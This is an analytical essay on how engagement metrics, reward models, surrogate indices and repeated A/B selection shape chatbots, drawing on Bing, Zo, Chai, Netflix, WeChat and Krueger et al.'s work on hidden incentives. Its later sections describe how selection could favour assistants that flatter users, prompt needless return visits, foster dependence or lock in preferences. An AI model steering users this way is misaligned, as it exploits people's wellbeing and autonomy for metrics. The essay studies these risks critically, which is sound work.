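Microsoft ran into the problem with using length as a metric before chatbots became common. In 2012, Kohavi and colleagues described an experiment in which a bug gave Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more ads, which now looked better than the results. Two of Bing's main business goals at the time were its share of all searches and its revenue per search. If Microsoft had judged experiments by short-term changes in queries and revenue per user, it would have kept the bug.

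Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The number of queries a search engine receives is the number of users times sessions per user times queries per session, where a session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The company decides how many users go into each arm, so a test can't measure a change in the number of users. Queries per session is ambiguous, since fewer queries may mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the key metric, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

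In an invented example, people normally use a search engine for 4 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 8 queries. When the results get worse, they have 3.9 sessions with 2.26 queries each, or about 8.8. Total queries rise by 10% even though people come back 2.5% less often. Total messages to an assistant can also rise while people return less often, if it needs five messages for a job that used to take two.

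The argument depends on people wanting to finish quickly. That is true of most searches and of much work with an assistant, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot for pleasure may not want to finish at all. Sessions per user can also be misleading at first. When Song and colleagues showed people worse search results, the number of sessions per user rose for three days.

Long sessions and frequent sessions don't always go together. Brinkman and Grudin (2024), in *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, analysed the chat logs of 2,000 users of Zo, a chatbot Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. The tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, while the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether a chatbot should encourage long conversations if people then return less, but stress that correlations can't settle this.

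Part of the pattern may be a statistical artefact. A single three-hour visit gives a user a very high average session length, whereas over fifty visits the long and short sessions almost always even out. A list of the users with the longest average sessions will therefore include many people who visited only a few times, even if long sessions don't discourage anyone from returning.

When Brinkman and Grudin grouped users by their apparent motive, conversation length and return visits often rose together. People who used Zo mainly for games and other built-in features averaged 3.3 sessions of 7.5 exchanges each. Those who treated Zo as a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges, and those who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4. Many in the friendship group seemed to be young people who complained of rejection and bullying. Zo may have comforted them or kept them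 from finding friends, and the counts would be the same either way. People who mostly swore at Zo also had above-average engagement.

### The Chai experiments

Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, has published one of the few direct comparisons of these metrics on real chatbot users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted to increase retention without paying people to rate responses, so they labelled each response by what the user did next. A response was good under the first label if the user continued the conversation, under the second if the user did not regenerate it, and under the third if both were true.

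The researchers trained a small language model on each kind of label to predict whether a response would count as good. This *reward model* gives a response $r$ the score $R(r)$. Every time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated $N$ possible responses, and the system displayed the one with the highest score:

$$r = \underset{r^1, \dots, r^N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; R(r^j)$$

This method is called best-of-$N$ selection. The chatbot, a model with 6 billion parameters that Chai had fine-tuned on novels, stayed the same. Going from 4 candidates to 8 made conversations 6.9% longer, but Chai stayed with 4 because using 8 doubled the computing required and could slow replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

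Chai tested new reward models in two stages. The first usually lasted twelve hours and compared average conversation length, measured in user messages, with and without the reward model. If the gain in length was larger than that of the best reward model so far, Chai ran a second stage, in which it split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and recorded who came back over thirty days.

Irvine and colleagues compared the three labels in a thirty-day test, with a separate group of new users for each reward model and another for the chatbot without one. The table shows changes relative to the group without a reward model. Length and regeneration cover all thirty days, and retention is for day 30.

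| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated responses | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model that rewarded continued conversation produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. The model that rewarded responses users did not regenerate barely changed conversation length but produced twice the gain in retention. A company's choice between the two would depend on which of these metrics it used.

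The regeneration rate would not have helped either, because it fell slightly more with the model that rewarded continuation than with the one Chai had trained to avoid regenerated responses.

The two-stage procedure could have rejected the better models. Suppose Chai had tested the continuation model first and the short test had shown the same gains in length as the table. The other two models would have failed to beat its 23.6% gain and never reached the retention test, so Chai would have kept the model with the worst retention of the three. This didn't happen, because the researchers put all three into the thirty-day test.

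As in the longer test, the continuation label outperformed the regeneration label in Chai's standard short tests, which used larger training sets. It increased conversation length by 51%, compared with 21% for the regeneration label.

Irvine and colleagues don't explain why the labels had such different effects. It may be easy to get one more message out of a user, for instance by ending on a question or a cliffhanger, without improving the conversation. A response that the user chose to keep was probably at least acceptable. Chai's results with star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad responses mattered more than producing outstanding ones. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least two stars out of four increased conversation length by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars increased it by 9.8%. One that predicted the top rating increased it by only 1.2%, which is within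 the margin of error.

Each label covered at most the next message or two, yet using the labels changed retention a month later. A developer can therefore train on very short-term reactions and still select for long-term return by measuring retention in the final test.

The published margins on the retention figures are about ±4.5 points, but it is unclear from the preprint whether these are standard errors or 95% intervals. If they are standard errors, the 12.6-point gap between the first two models is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The 5.6-point lead of the combined label over the regeneration label is less certain. The preprint also has unfilled placeholders where some numbers should be. The chatbot was small even by 2023 standards, and people used it for entertainment. Irvine and colleagues do not report whether the extra visits benefited users.

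### Starting well and lasting

A follow-up from Chai offers a way to separate a strong start from a slow decline. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tracked what share of a group of new users was active at each time $t$ after the start. They found that a simple curve describes it well:

$$E(t) = \alpha t^{\gamma}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the initial level of engagement, or more exactly the level at $t = 1$. The exponent $\gamma$ is negative if engagement declines, and the closer it is to zero, the slower the decline. To compare a new version with a control, Lu and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between the two curves:

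$$\log \frac{E_{\text{new}}(t)}{E_{\text{control}}(t)} = \log\frac{\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\alpha_{\text{control}}} + (\gamma_{\text{new}} - \gamma_{\text{control}})\log t$$

This is a straight line when plotted against $\log t$. Its intercept shows which version starts better, and its slope which one lasts better. In the earlier Chai test, retention gains grew roughly in line with the logarithm of time, as they would if the curves had slightly different exponents.

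Suppose a charming version starts with 50% of users active on day 1 and has $\gamma = -0.5$, while a plainer one starts with 40% and has $\gamma = -0.4$.

| Day | Charming version, share active | Plainer version, share active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 7 | 18.9% | 18.4% |
| 14 | 13.4% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| 90 | 5.3% | 6.6% |

The curves cross just after day 9, but the crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the plainer version had $\gamma = -0.45$ instead, it would take almost three months to catch up, even though its users would leave more slowly the whole time. Researchers could detect the slower departures from the slope well before the curves crossed, but only if the test had enough users to measure the slope accurately.

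Lu and colleagues saw this pattern when they compared retention. Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, started with lower retention than a blend of three small models, including Vicuna, that took random turns to answer. Vicuna's retention then declined more slowly, and the researchers estimate that it would take about a year to catch up.

The one-year estimate extrapolates twelvefold from a thirty-day test, and it doesn't match the published coefficients. If the logarithms are base 10, the coefficients imply a crossing at about 32 days, though rounding alone could move it anywhere from ten days to seven months. Lu and colleagues also give the group size as 5,000 in one place and at least 10,000 in another. The curve is useful for thinking about engagement, but the one-year figure is a rough guess at best.

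### Day-N retention and daily active users

Day-30 retention gives a company no direct reason to prolong a conversation, since a user who comes back for one question counts as much as one who chats for hours. That makes the metric harder to inflate with tricks like the manipulative goodbyes. But it also counts people who open the app on day 30 because of a notification, a subscription they feel they should use, or a habit they would like to break.

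DAU combines the retention of everyone who has ever joined. If $A$ new people join each day and a share $R(k)$ of them are active $k$ days later, then

$$\text{DAU} = A \times \bigl(R(0) + R(1) + R(2) + \dots\bigr),$$

where the sum goes back to the first users and $R(0) = 1$, because everybody is active on the day they join. The number therefore responds slowly to changes in retention. Suppose that 1,000 people a day join each of the two versions in the last table. Leaving out the day they join, the charming version has about 4,790 daily users after a month and the plainer one about 4,730, even though the plainer one already has better day-30 retention. It takes the lead after about five weeks, and after 90 days it is ahead by 9,500 to 8,780.

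In the same calculation, DAU also depends on $A$, the number of people who join. A chatbot that gets attention with its extravagant compliments could attract enough new users to keep DAU high even if they soon leave. An A/B test removes this effect because the company decides how many users each arm gets. It also removes the growth that a good assistant gets when people recommend it to friends. Kohavi and colleagues acknowledge that they can only assume a better experience brings in more users.

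Daily active users (DAU) counts each person at most once a day, so it favours use that is spread over more days. If a user has to return on Tuesday because the assistant left part of Monday's job unfinished, the company records two active days instead of one. A bookkeeper who asks one tax question a quarter adds almost nothing to average DAU, however good the answers are. The company could raise DAU far more by giving her a reason to open the app every morning, whether or not she needs to.

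## Predicting long-term retention from a short test

A company that wants more daily active users in six months usually has to choose between versions after a week or two. It can still pursue that goal if something it measures in the first week predicts who will still be using the product six months later. A short-term measurement used this way is called a *proxy metric*. Chai used conversation length as a proxy metric, but it predicted retention poorly.

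### The surrogate index

A surrogate index turns one or more proxies into a prediction of the long-run outcome. Let $Y$ be that outcome (here, whether a user is active on day 180), $S$ the user's proxies from the test window, and $X$ what the company knew about the user beforehand, such as country or past use. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define the index as the average long-run outcome of people with the same proxies and traits:

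$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

The company estimates this function from past data, where it already knows $Y$. It then calculates the index for every user in the new test and compares the averages of the two arms:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{new}} \hat{\mu}(S_i, X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}} \hat{\mu}(S_i, X_i)$$

In the following invented example, the only proxy is the number of days on which a user was active in the first week.

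| Active days in first week | Past users still active on day 180 | Users in test, old version | Users in test, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 10% | 50% | 46% |
| 2–4 | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| 5–7 | 60% | 20% | 22% |

The index for the old version is 0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 30 + 0.20 × 60 = 26.0%. For the new version it is 27.4%, so after a week of testing the company predicts that retention on day 180 will be 1.4 percentage points higher.

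The prediction is also less noisy than the outcome itself, because the index replaces each user's yes-or-no outcome with an average. With 10,000 users per arm, the prediction's standard error is about 0.27 points, compared with 0.63 points if the company waited and counted who was active on day 180. But the 0.27 figure excludes any error in the first two columns of the table, and it is of little use if the method's assumptions are false.

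There are two main assumptions, besides the random assignment that an A/B test provides anyway. *Surrogacy* requires that the version affects $Y$ only through $S$. Among users with the same proxies and traits, those on the new version must be just as likely to be active on day 180 as those on the old one. With $W$ for the version a user gets, this is

$$W \perp Y \mid S, X,$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". *Comparability* requires the relation between the proxies and the long-run outcome to be the same in the new test as in the past data:

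$$P(Y \mid S, X, \text{past}) = P(Y \mid S, X, \text{test})$$

The company can't check surrogacy with the data it uses for the index, because the test ends before long-run outcomes can be observed and the past data don't include the new version. The company would need a long experiment to observe the new version, the proxies and the long-run outcomes together.

Athey and colleagues had long-run data from a job-training programme in California. They hid the long-run outcomes at one site, Riverside, and predicted them from participants' outcomes in the first six quarters, using the relation between early and late outcomes at three other sites. The prediction came close to the effect measured over nine years, and its standard error was 35% smaller. They suggest building a "library" of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

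### Where the prediction comes from

The simplest predictor is an *autosurrogate*, the short-run value of the long-run metric. A company that cares about daily use in six months looks at daily use this week, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor. Participants in the workshop on long-term evaluation agreed that autosurrogates are often hard to improve on, although they mostly judged a predictor by whether it led to the right decision. Sigerson and colleagues note that this may be an easier standard than estimating the size of the effect accurately.

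The Netflix study of 200 tests used a slightly more flexible autosurrogate. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the first 14 days its own weight,

$$\hat{\mu}_i = \hat{\beta}_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14} \hat{\beta}_t\, Y_{it},$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the outcome of member $i$ on day $t$ and $\hat{\mu}_i$ is that member's predicted daily average over 63 days. They learned the weights either from the same members' behaviour in the 63 days before the test or from another test in the same part of the product, and the two approaches gave very similar results.

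The index had a precision of 79% and a recall of 65%, so for every 100 arms that deserved a launch on the 63-day result, Netflix would have launched 65, plus about 17 that did not deserve it. These figures are weak evidence of how well the index would work for a six-month goal, because its target is only two months ahead.

Participants also listed cases in which an autosurrogate does badly. Sometimes none exists, because a one-week test can't measure a short-term version of monthly active users. Rare events such as travel bookings need other signals, and early revenue can mislead when a platform earns it at the expense of engagement. Autosurrogates also do badly for new products and radical changes to old ones. An assistant that remembers every past conversation might have this problem when it first appears, because nobody has yet used one for six months.

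A company can add other proxies and learn their weights from the records of ordinary users. These data are plentiful, but people who use a product a lot now may also use it a lot later for reasons that have nothing to do with the product. The workshop's example is free time. Suppose half of an assistant's users have plenty of free time, are active on six days in the first week, and have a 60% chance of being active on day 180. The other half are busy, with two active days and a 20% chance. A regression on these users would associate each extra active day with a 10-percentage-point increase in day-180 retention. If a new version raises the average by 0.2 active days, the index predicts a gain of 2 percentage points, even if the extra visits don't change whether anybody stays.

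Surrogacy fails in this example. Among users with the same number of visits, those on the new version have less free time on average, because the assistant accounts for some of their visits. They are therefore less likely to be active on day 180 than those on the old version. Adding past activity to $X$ would help, but new users have none.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, various observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-run effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. But two organisations at the workshop said effects on their observational indices were highly correlated with long-run effects. An index that overstates every gain can still rank the versions correctly. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies run so few long experiments that such comparisons often have little power to detect a bad index.

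Participants preferred to learn from past experiments, treating each one as a single data point. A company checks whether changes that raised a proxy in the first week also raised retention months later. Random assignment gives both arms the same amount of free time, so free time can't explain the difference between them. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has proxies, and many organisations don't have enough.

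Chance differences between users can also make early effects seem to predict late ones. Suppose a company runs experiments in which both arms get the same product. By chance, some arms contain more heavy users, and these arms look better on both day 7 and day 60. A regression across the experiments then shows a strong relation between the estimated early and late effects, although the true effects are all zero. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly into two halves and estimate the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other.

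DoorDash, the delivery company, has run enough long experiments to try this approach. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) used 196 of them to predict the effect on day 55 from the effects on days 6 to 19. For each new experiment, they used only past experiments whose early effects had followed a similar path. When they replayed the experiments in chronological order, this method predicted the later effects better than two methods based on the outcome levels in each arm. They couldn't compare it with a full surrogate index because they had only daily averages, not data on individual users.

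The DoorDash data also give a reason to doubt the standard assumptions. If surrogacy and comparability both held and the relation were linear, treatment effects would develop over time in the same way as the outcomes themselves, but they did not (p = 0.00002).

### Changes that stay in place

The job training in California ended, but a company that launches a new assistant leaves it in place. The new version keeps affecting users after the test, and that later influence can't pass through proxies the company has already measured. Sigerson and colleagues therefore count a permanent change as a violation of surrogacy.

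To see how large the error can be, suppose that in past data a user's expected number of active days next week is 1 plus half of this week's number. The average then stays at 2 days a week. A new version adds 0.05 days every week for as long as people have it. A company tests it for one week and applies the relation from its past data.

| Week | Actual effect, days per week | Effect predicted from week 1 |
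|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| Long run | 0.100 | 0 |

The effect doubles, but the index predicts that it will vanish. The calculation is right for a different situation, in which users have the new version for a week and then go back to the old one. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, where 1 stands for a period with the new version and 0 for a period without it, the index estimates

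$$E[\,Y_T(1,\dots,1,0,\dots,0) - Y_T(0,\dots,0)\,]$$

when the company wants to know

$$E[\,Y_T(1,\dots,1) - Y_T(0,\dots,0)\,].$$

Their method, which they tested at WeChat, estimates how behaviour in one period leads to behaviour in the next, separately for each arm. It then feeds each prediction into the following one until it reaches the date of interest. In the example above, the rule is "1 plus half" for the old version and "1.05 plus half" for the new one. Repeating them gives the correct long-run effect of 0.1 days. The method assumes that the proxies at each step carry all the influence of earlier periods, which is its version of surrogacy, and that the rules stay the same in later periods.

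WeChat ran two long experiments on its search function. The first gave users shortcuts to small apps they had recently used, and ran for seven weeks with 1.3 million users. Using data from the first two weeks, the researchers' prediction method overestimated the effect in week 7 by only about 5%. The second showed trending topics in the search box, and ran for 20 weeks with 3.6 million users. The effect had no clear trend for seven weeks and then declined steadily, and WeChat decided not to launch the feature. The method predicted the decline when given eight to ten weeks of data, but by then the decline was starting or already under way.

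Huang and colleagues compared their method with the common practice of assuming that the early effect will continue unchanged, making six comparisons across the two experiments. Their method had less bias in all six. Its mean squared error, which also counts random error, was higher in five, because mistakes in one week's prediction carry over into the next. A company that wants to know the direction of change would probably prefer their method, but one that needs a precise figure might do better by assuming a constant effect.

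### Gaming the proxy

According to the workshop participants, a surrogate index generally works only for the kind of experiment it came from. One of them described how a company can make its own index unreliable. Suppose that, in past experiments, changes that raised engagement on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team that wants a good score could then send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, and the index predicts a long-run gain. But the earlier changes may have raised day-7 engagement by improving the product, which the notification doesn't do.

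The regression in the free-time example added 10 points to the day-180 prediction for each active day. If a notification brought 30% of users back for one extra day, the regression would predict a gain of 3 points on day 180, but the true gain could be zero.

An assistant could have the same effect without a separate notification system, for example by ending conversations with a suggestion that the user report back tomorrow. This is inference, since none of the studies above tested an index on a chatbot. Nobody would have to design this behavior. If one candidate version happens to do it more than another, and the company chooses between them using an index that rewards return visits in the first week, the version that prompts more visits has an advantage.

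The predicted gain could still be real. Some people who return because the assistant asked them to may get into the habit of opening it every morning, just as part of the effect of Pinterest's badges lasted more than a year. The index would then have predicted retention correctly, and the company would have selected for lasting influence using a proxy that covered only a week.

### When a short test rewards lasting influence

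A company can observe effects only within the test window, but a good index lets it choose between versions based on their predicted effects after the window ends. In the earlier example, the flattering version has raised daily use by 0.71% on day 7 and the habit-forming version by 0.15%, so a company using an autosurrogate would pick the flattering version.

Now suppose the company has learned from past experiments that effects which grow during the first week tend to keep growing. It predicts the long-run effect by taking the effect on day 7 and adding twice the change since day 1. The flattering version fell by 0.24 points over those six days and the habit-forming one rose by 0.13, so the predictions are

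$$0.71 - 2 \times 0.24 \approx 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.15 + 2 \times 0.13 \approx 0.40.$$

The habit-forming version wins after one week, long before most of the habit has formed. The factor of two is invented, but any factor above about 1.5 gives the same winner. But the company would need an enormous test because the habit-forming version's effect is still so small on day 7.

A short test rewards lasting influence in this way only if the influence changes the proxies during the test window and similar changes have led to higher retention in the past. The first condition is plausible for an assistant that people open a little more often each day. The second is harder to establish. The published checks at Netflix and DoorDash extend to about two months, and the longest at WeChat to 20 weeks, so even outside chatbots there is little evidence that a single week of data can predict retention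 six months ahead.

Companies have a statistical reason to rely on proxies even when they can measure retention during the test. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, explains that most changes at a subscription service such as Netflix affect retention too little for an ordinary test to detect. He proposes basing the launch decision on a weighted average of the estimated effects on the proxy, $\hat{P}$, and on the long-run goal, $\hat{Y}$:

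$$\hat{Z} = a\hat{P} + (1-a)\hat{Y}$$

The best weight $a$ depends on how well the proxy tracked the goal in past experiments and on the size of the test. With the settings of Chou's simulations, his approximate formula implies that the proxy accounts for about 99% of the combined metric at 1,000 users per arm and 56% at 20,000, after each weight is multiplied by the typical size of a true effect. In an infinitely large test, only retention would count. A small company that says it optimizes for retention may therefore be choosing almost entirely on first-week engagement. A stricter significance threshold favors precise proxies, sometimes over ones that track the goal better. A better proxy makes it worth running more and smaller tests.

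An index can also work against short-term pleasing. If past experiments show that changes which raised thumbs-ups did not improve later retention, thumbs-ups will have a weight near zero in the index, and a version that gets more of them through flattery will gain almost nothing from them.

A short test cannot detect influence that develops after it ends. Someone may use an assistant like everybody else in the first week and begin to doubt his own judgement only in the fourth month. No weighting of his early visits can predict this unless earlier users went the same way. Other influence does not change long-term retention. A woman who already opens the assistant every day for recipes may start asking it whether to leave her job, and then whether to leave her husband. She counts as one daily active user throughout, so even a perfect prediction of her retention would not reveal the change.

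## Repeated selection: how short-sighted training can yield long-horizon behaviour

Meta tested eight successive versions of its social chat model for only a week each, but the series as a whole may still have picked up effects that take longer to appear. An experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) suggests how. Very simple programs were trained only on their present reward, but when an outer procedure kept copying the best performers, some of the programs came to sacrifice present reward for future reward.

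### Incentives that training can hide

If developers score a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for example by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden* from that learner. Whenever some readers are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. This incentive can stay hidden if the recommender learns only from the current click, not from who comes back. It may be revealed if somebody trains many recommenders in parallel and keeps those with the best scores a few weeks later.

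A learner may not act on an incentive even when it is revealed, because the behaviour that exploits it is too hard to learn or because other improvements raise its reward more. So if a recommender doesn't drive readers away, it is hard to tell whether the incentive is hidden or the recommender is just weak. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should act on any incentive revealed to it.

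### A game against one's past self

In the main test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. On each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the previous one.

| Previous step | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting pays 1/2 more now in either row, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by 1. A program that always defects earns −1/2 per step and one that always cooperates earns 0. If a program cooperates with probability $p$ on every step, its average reward is

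$$p - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = -\frac{1-p}{2},$$

so more cooperation always means more reward in the long run and less on the present step.

The names "cooperate" and "defect" are confusing because the program is supposed to be short-sighted, so it passes the test by defecting, and cooperation counts as failure. For a chatbot, "cooperation" would be anything that lowers the user's approval of the assistant today but brings the user back tomorrow.

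The basic learner has one adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. Training makes an action more likely if it brings more reward on the same step, and gives later rewards no weight. Programs trained this way learned to defect.

The other unit test is a prediction task. The program guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. Such a guess raises the expected error by at least 0.25 on the current round but lowers it by the other number's entire variance on the next. Ordinary training also passed this test.

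### What copying changed

Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, the *interval*, the procedure compares their scores and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on only the last step of the interval, so the copying, like the learners' own training, did not add up rewards over time.

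With this outer loop, programs often failed both tests. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more common. Shorter intervals mean more copying and less time in between for the ordinary training that pushes programs towards defection. Population size matters because copying can only spread tendencies that some program already has. Each program's initial probability of cooperating in the game is drawn at random, and about 2.3% of draws are above 88%. A population of 10 will usually have no program above that level, while a population of 1,000 will have about 23.

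The programs failed even at interval 1, where the procedure copies the top scorers after every step, based on that step's reward alone. This is probably because a program's current reward depends on its past actions. A program that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it earns 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Copying the top scorers therefore favours cooperators.

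The exception is a program that has just switched to defecting, which earns 1/2. In an example with five programs, all of them cooperate until the first one, A1, switches. The only training is that the best program overwrites the worst after each step.

| Step | Programs defecting | Reward of A1 | Reward of A2 | Reward of A3 to A5 | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | A1 overwrites A2 |
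| 2 | A1, A2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | A2 overwrites A1, no change |
| 3 | A1, A2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | A cooperator overwrites A1 |
| 4 | A2 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | A cooperator overwrites A1, no change |
| 5 | A2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | A cooperator overwrites A2 |
| 6 | None | 0 | −1 | 0 | A cooperator overwrites A2, no change |
| 7 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No change |

Krueger and colleagues work through the first two steps and write that the cycle then repeats. But if one continues with the same rules, defection dies out. It spreads to one other program, and then both do worse because they defected.

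Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In the first, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Cooperation appeared only when $T$ was greater than 1, as expected if a longer time scale was the only cause. The second experiment had no outer loop. The program kept a running average of the immediate reward for each action and usually chose the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs it ended up cooperating most of the time. When the program mostly cooperates, most of its cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves, which makes cooperating look better than it is. But the researchers had to give the program a made-up record of a low reward for defecting and start it in the cooperative state. Without this setup it always learned to defect, so the correlation between successive moves is a fragile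 cause on its own.

### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article to see whether the unit tests predict anything about a more realistic system. Seeing an article raises a user's interest in that topic. Users visit more often if they like what they see and less often if they dislike it. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the next click.

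The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the site, and ran 20 trials with copying and 20 without. In the trials with copying, they compared the recommenders' accuracy every 10 steps. Accuracy rose faster with copying, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, a site usually had only one type of user left.

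Some drift happens in this simulation whatever the recommender does, and a more accurate recommender might cause more of it even without selection, so it is fairer to compare recommenders of equal accuracy. In that comparison, copying increased drift only above 60% accuracy, and below that it was associated with less drift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The result also holds only when the simulation is set so that the mix of users changes faster than their interests do.

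### From simulated learners to product tests

Krueger and colleagues did not study chatbots or A/B tests, so the following comparison is inference.

| In the simulations | In product testing |
|---|---|
| Learner | Candidate version of the assistant |
| The learner's copy of the environment | The users in one arm |
| Interval | Test window |
| Score on the last step | Metric at the end of the test |
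| Copying the best performers | Launch |

Selection is much weaker in product testing than in the simulations, which compared 10 to 1,000 learners and copied learners every few steps. A typical product test compares a few versions, and Meta launched a new version about once a month.

The bigger difference is what happens to the users. In the simulations, a successful learner stays in its own environment and benefits from everything it has done there. A company gives the winner to everybody and then draws new random groups for the next test. Suppose that user $i$ brings a habit worth $h_i$ into a test, and that version $v$ adds $g_v(T)$ over a window of length $T$. The difference between the arms is

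$$(\bar{h}_{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_{\text{old}}) + g_{\text{new}}(T) - g_{\text{old}}(T).$$

The bracketed term is zero on average because the company assigned users at random. Habits from earlier releases therefore cancel out, and only what happens during the test affects the expected result.

The same thing happens in the game. Suppose one arm gets a version that always cooperates and the other gets a version that always defects. If everyone previously used a cooperating version, the cooperating arm earns 0 on the first step and the defecting arm earns 1/2. If everyone previously used a defecting version, they earn −1 and −1/2. Defection leads by 1/2 in both cases. From the second step on, each arm's past is determined by its own version, and cooperation leads by 1/2. Defection therefore wins a one-step test. Cooperation wins a test judged on its last step if the test lasts at least two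 steps, and a test judged on the average if it lasts at least three.

Random assignment therefore removes one of the two causes of failure, the correlation between a program's current and past behaviour. The other cause remains whenever the window is long enough for a program to gain more from influencing the user than it gave up to do so.

In the game, that takes one step, but a one-week product test captures too little of a slow habit to detect it reliably. Shorter tests allow more launches, but each test captures less of any habit, so the finding that shorter intervals cause more failures probably doesn't carry over to products.

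### When inherited habits don't cancel

The formula assumes that an old habit is worth the same under both versions, but some habits fade unless the assistant maintains them. In an invented example, everyone has long used a habit-forming assistant that raises daily use by 1%. A plainer candidate is more useful, which immediately adds 0.2%, but it doesn't maintain the habit, so the habit's effect fades with a half-life of 30 days. After a week the plainer version has lost 0.15% and leads by 0.05%. After two weeks it has lost 0.28% and trails by 0.08%. The earlier release therefore wins any test longer than about ten days, because of a habit it created before the test began. If the habit lasted without maintenance, the plainer version would win a test of any length.

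Habits can also change what people want from an assistant. Someone who has received ready-made emails for a year may dislike a version that asks her to write the first draft. Both arms of the test contain equal shares of such people, so the comparison is fair, but the winner may differ from that of the same test a year earlier.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem, which they call lock-in, for systems trained on a user's stated preferences. A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences may keep steering the person back to them. Asking the person again later may not help, because by then they may sincerely want things to stay as they are.

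A company-wide target for daily active users, such as OpenAI's, compares this year's users with last year's rather than one random group with another, so it counts both inherited habits and new ones but can't show which release caused any growth. It could still select for lasting influence if managers keep whatever practices coincided with growth. Competition between companies may match the simulations even more closely, though this too is an inference, because each company has its own users with their own history, and rivals copy the products that do best.

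### Moving users between versions

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step. A program that cooperates still lowers its own score, but the next program to arrive gets the benefit. Since programs are copied based on their relative scores, cooperating under this scheme helps a competitor.

This reduced cooperation to almost the level seen with ordinary training in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of 1, where programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

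Drawing new groups for each A/B test resembles context swapping, but the company swaps users only between tests, while context swapping does so at every step. To copy it fully, a company would have to give people a different version on each visit. It could still compare thumbs-ups, but not return visits, so it would fail to detect both dependence and good answers whose value users discover a week later.

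In the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift when combined with copying, and without copying it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit that environment because the copies of the site become less alike over time, so each swap gives a recommender users for whom different recommendations are best. The arms of a short product test probably stay more alike, since they start as random samples of the same population and have only a few weeks to diverge.

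Persistent memory makes it harder to separate an assistant's old influence from its new influence. If the stored memories follow users into their new arms, both arms start with equally good memories on average, though the current version may still have an advantage if it makes better use of notes it wrote itself. If a new version has to start with an empty memory, it may lose only because the current version has months of stored memories about its users.

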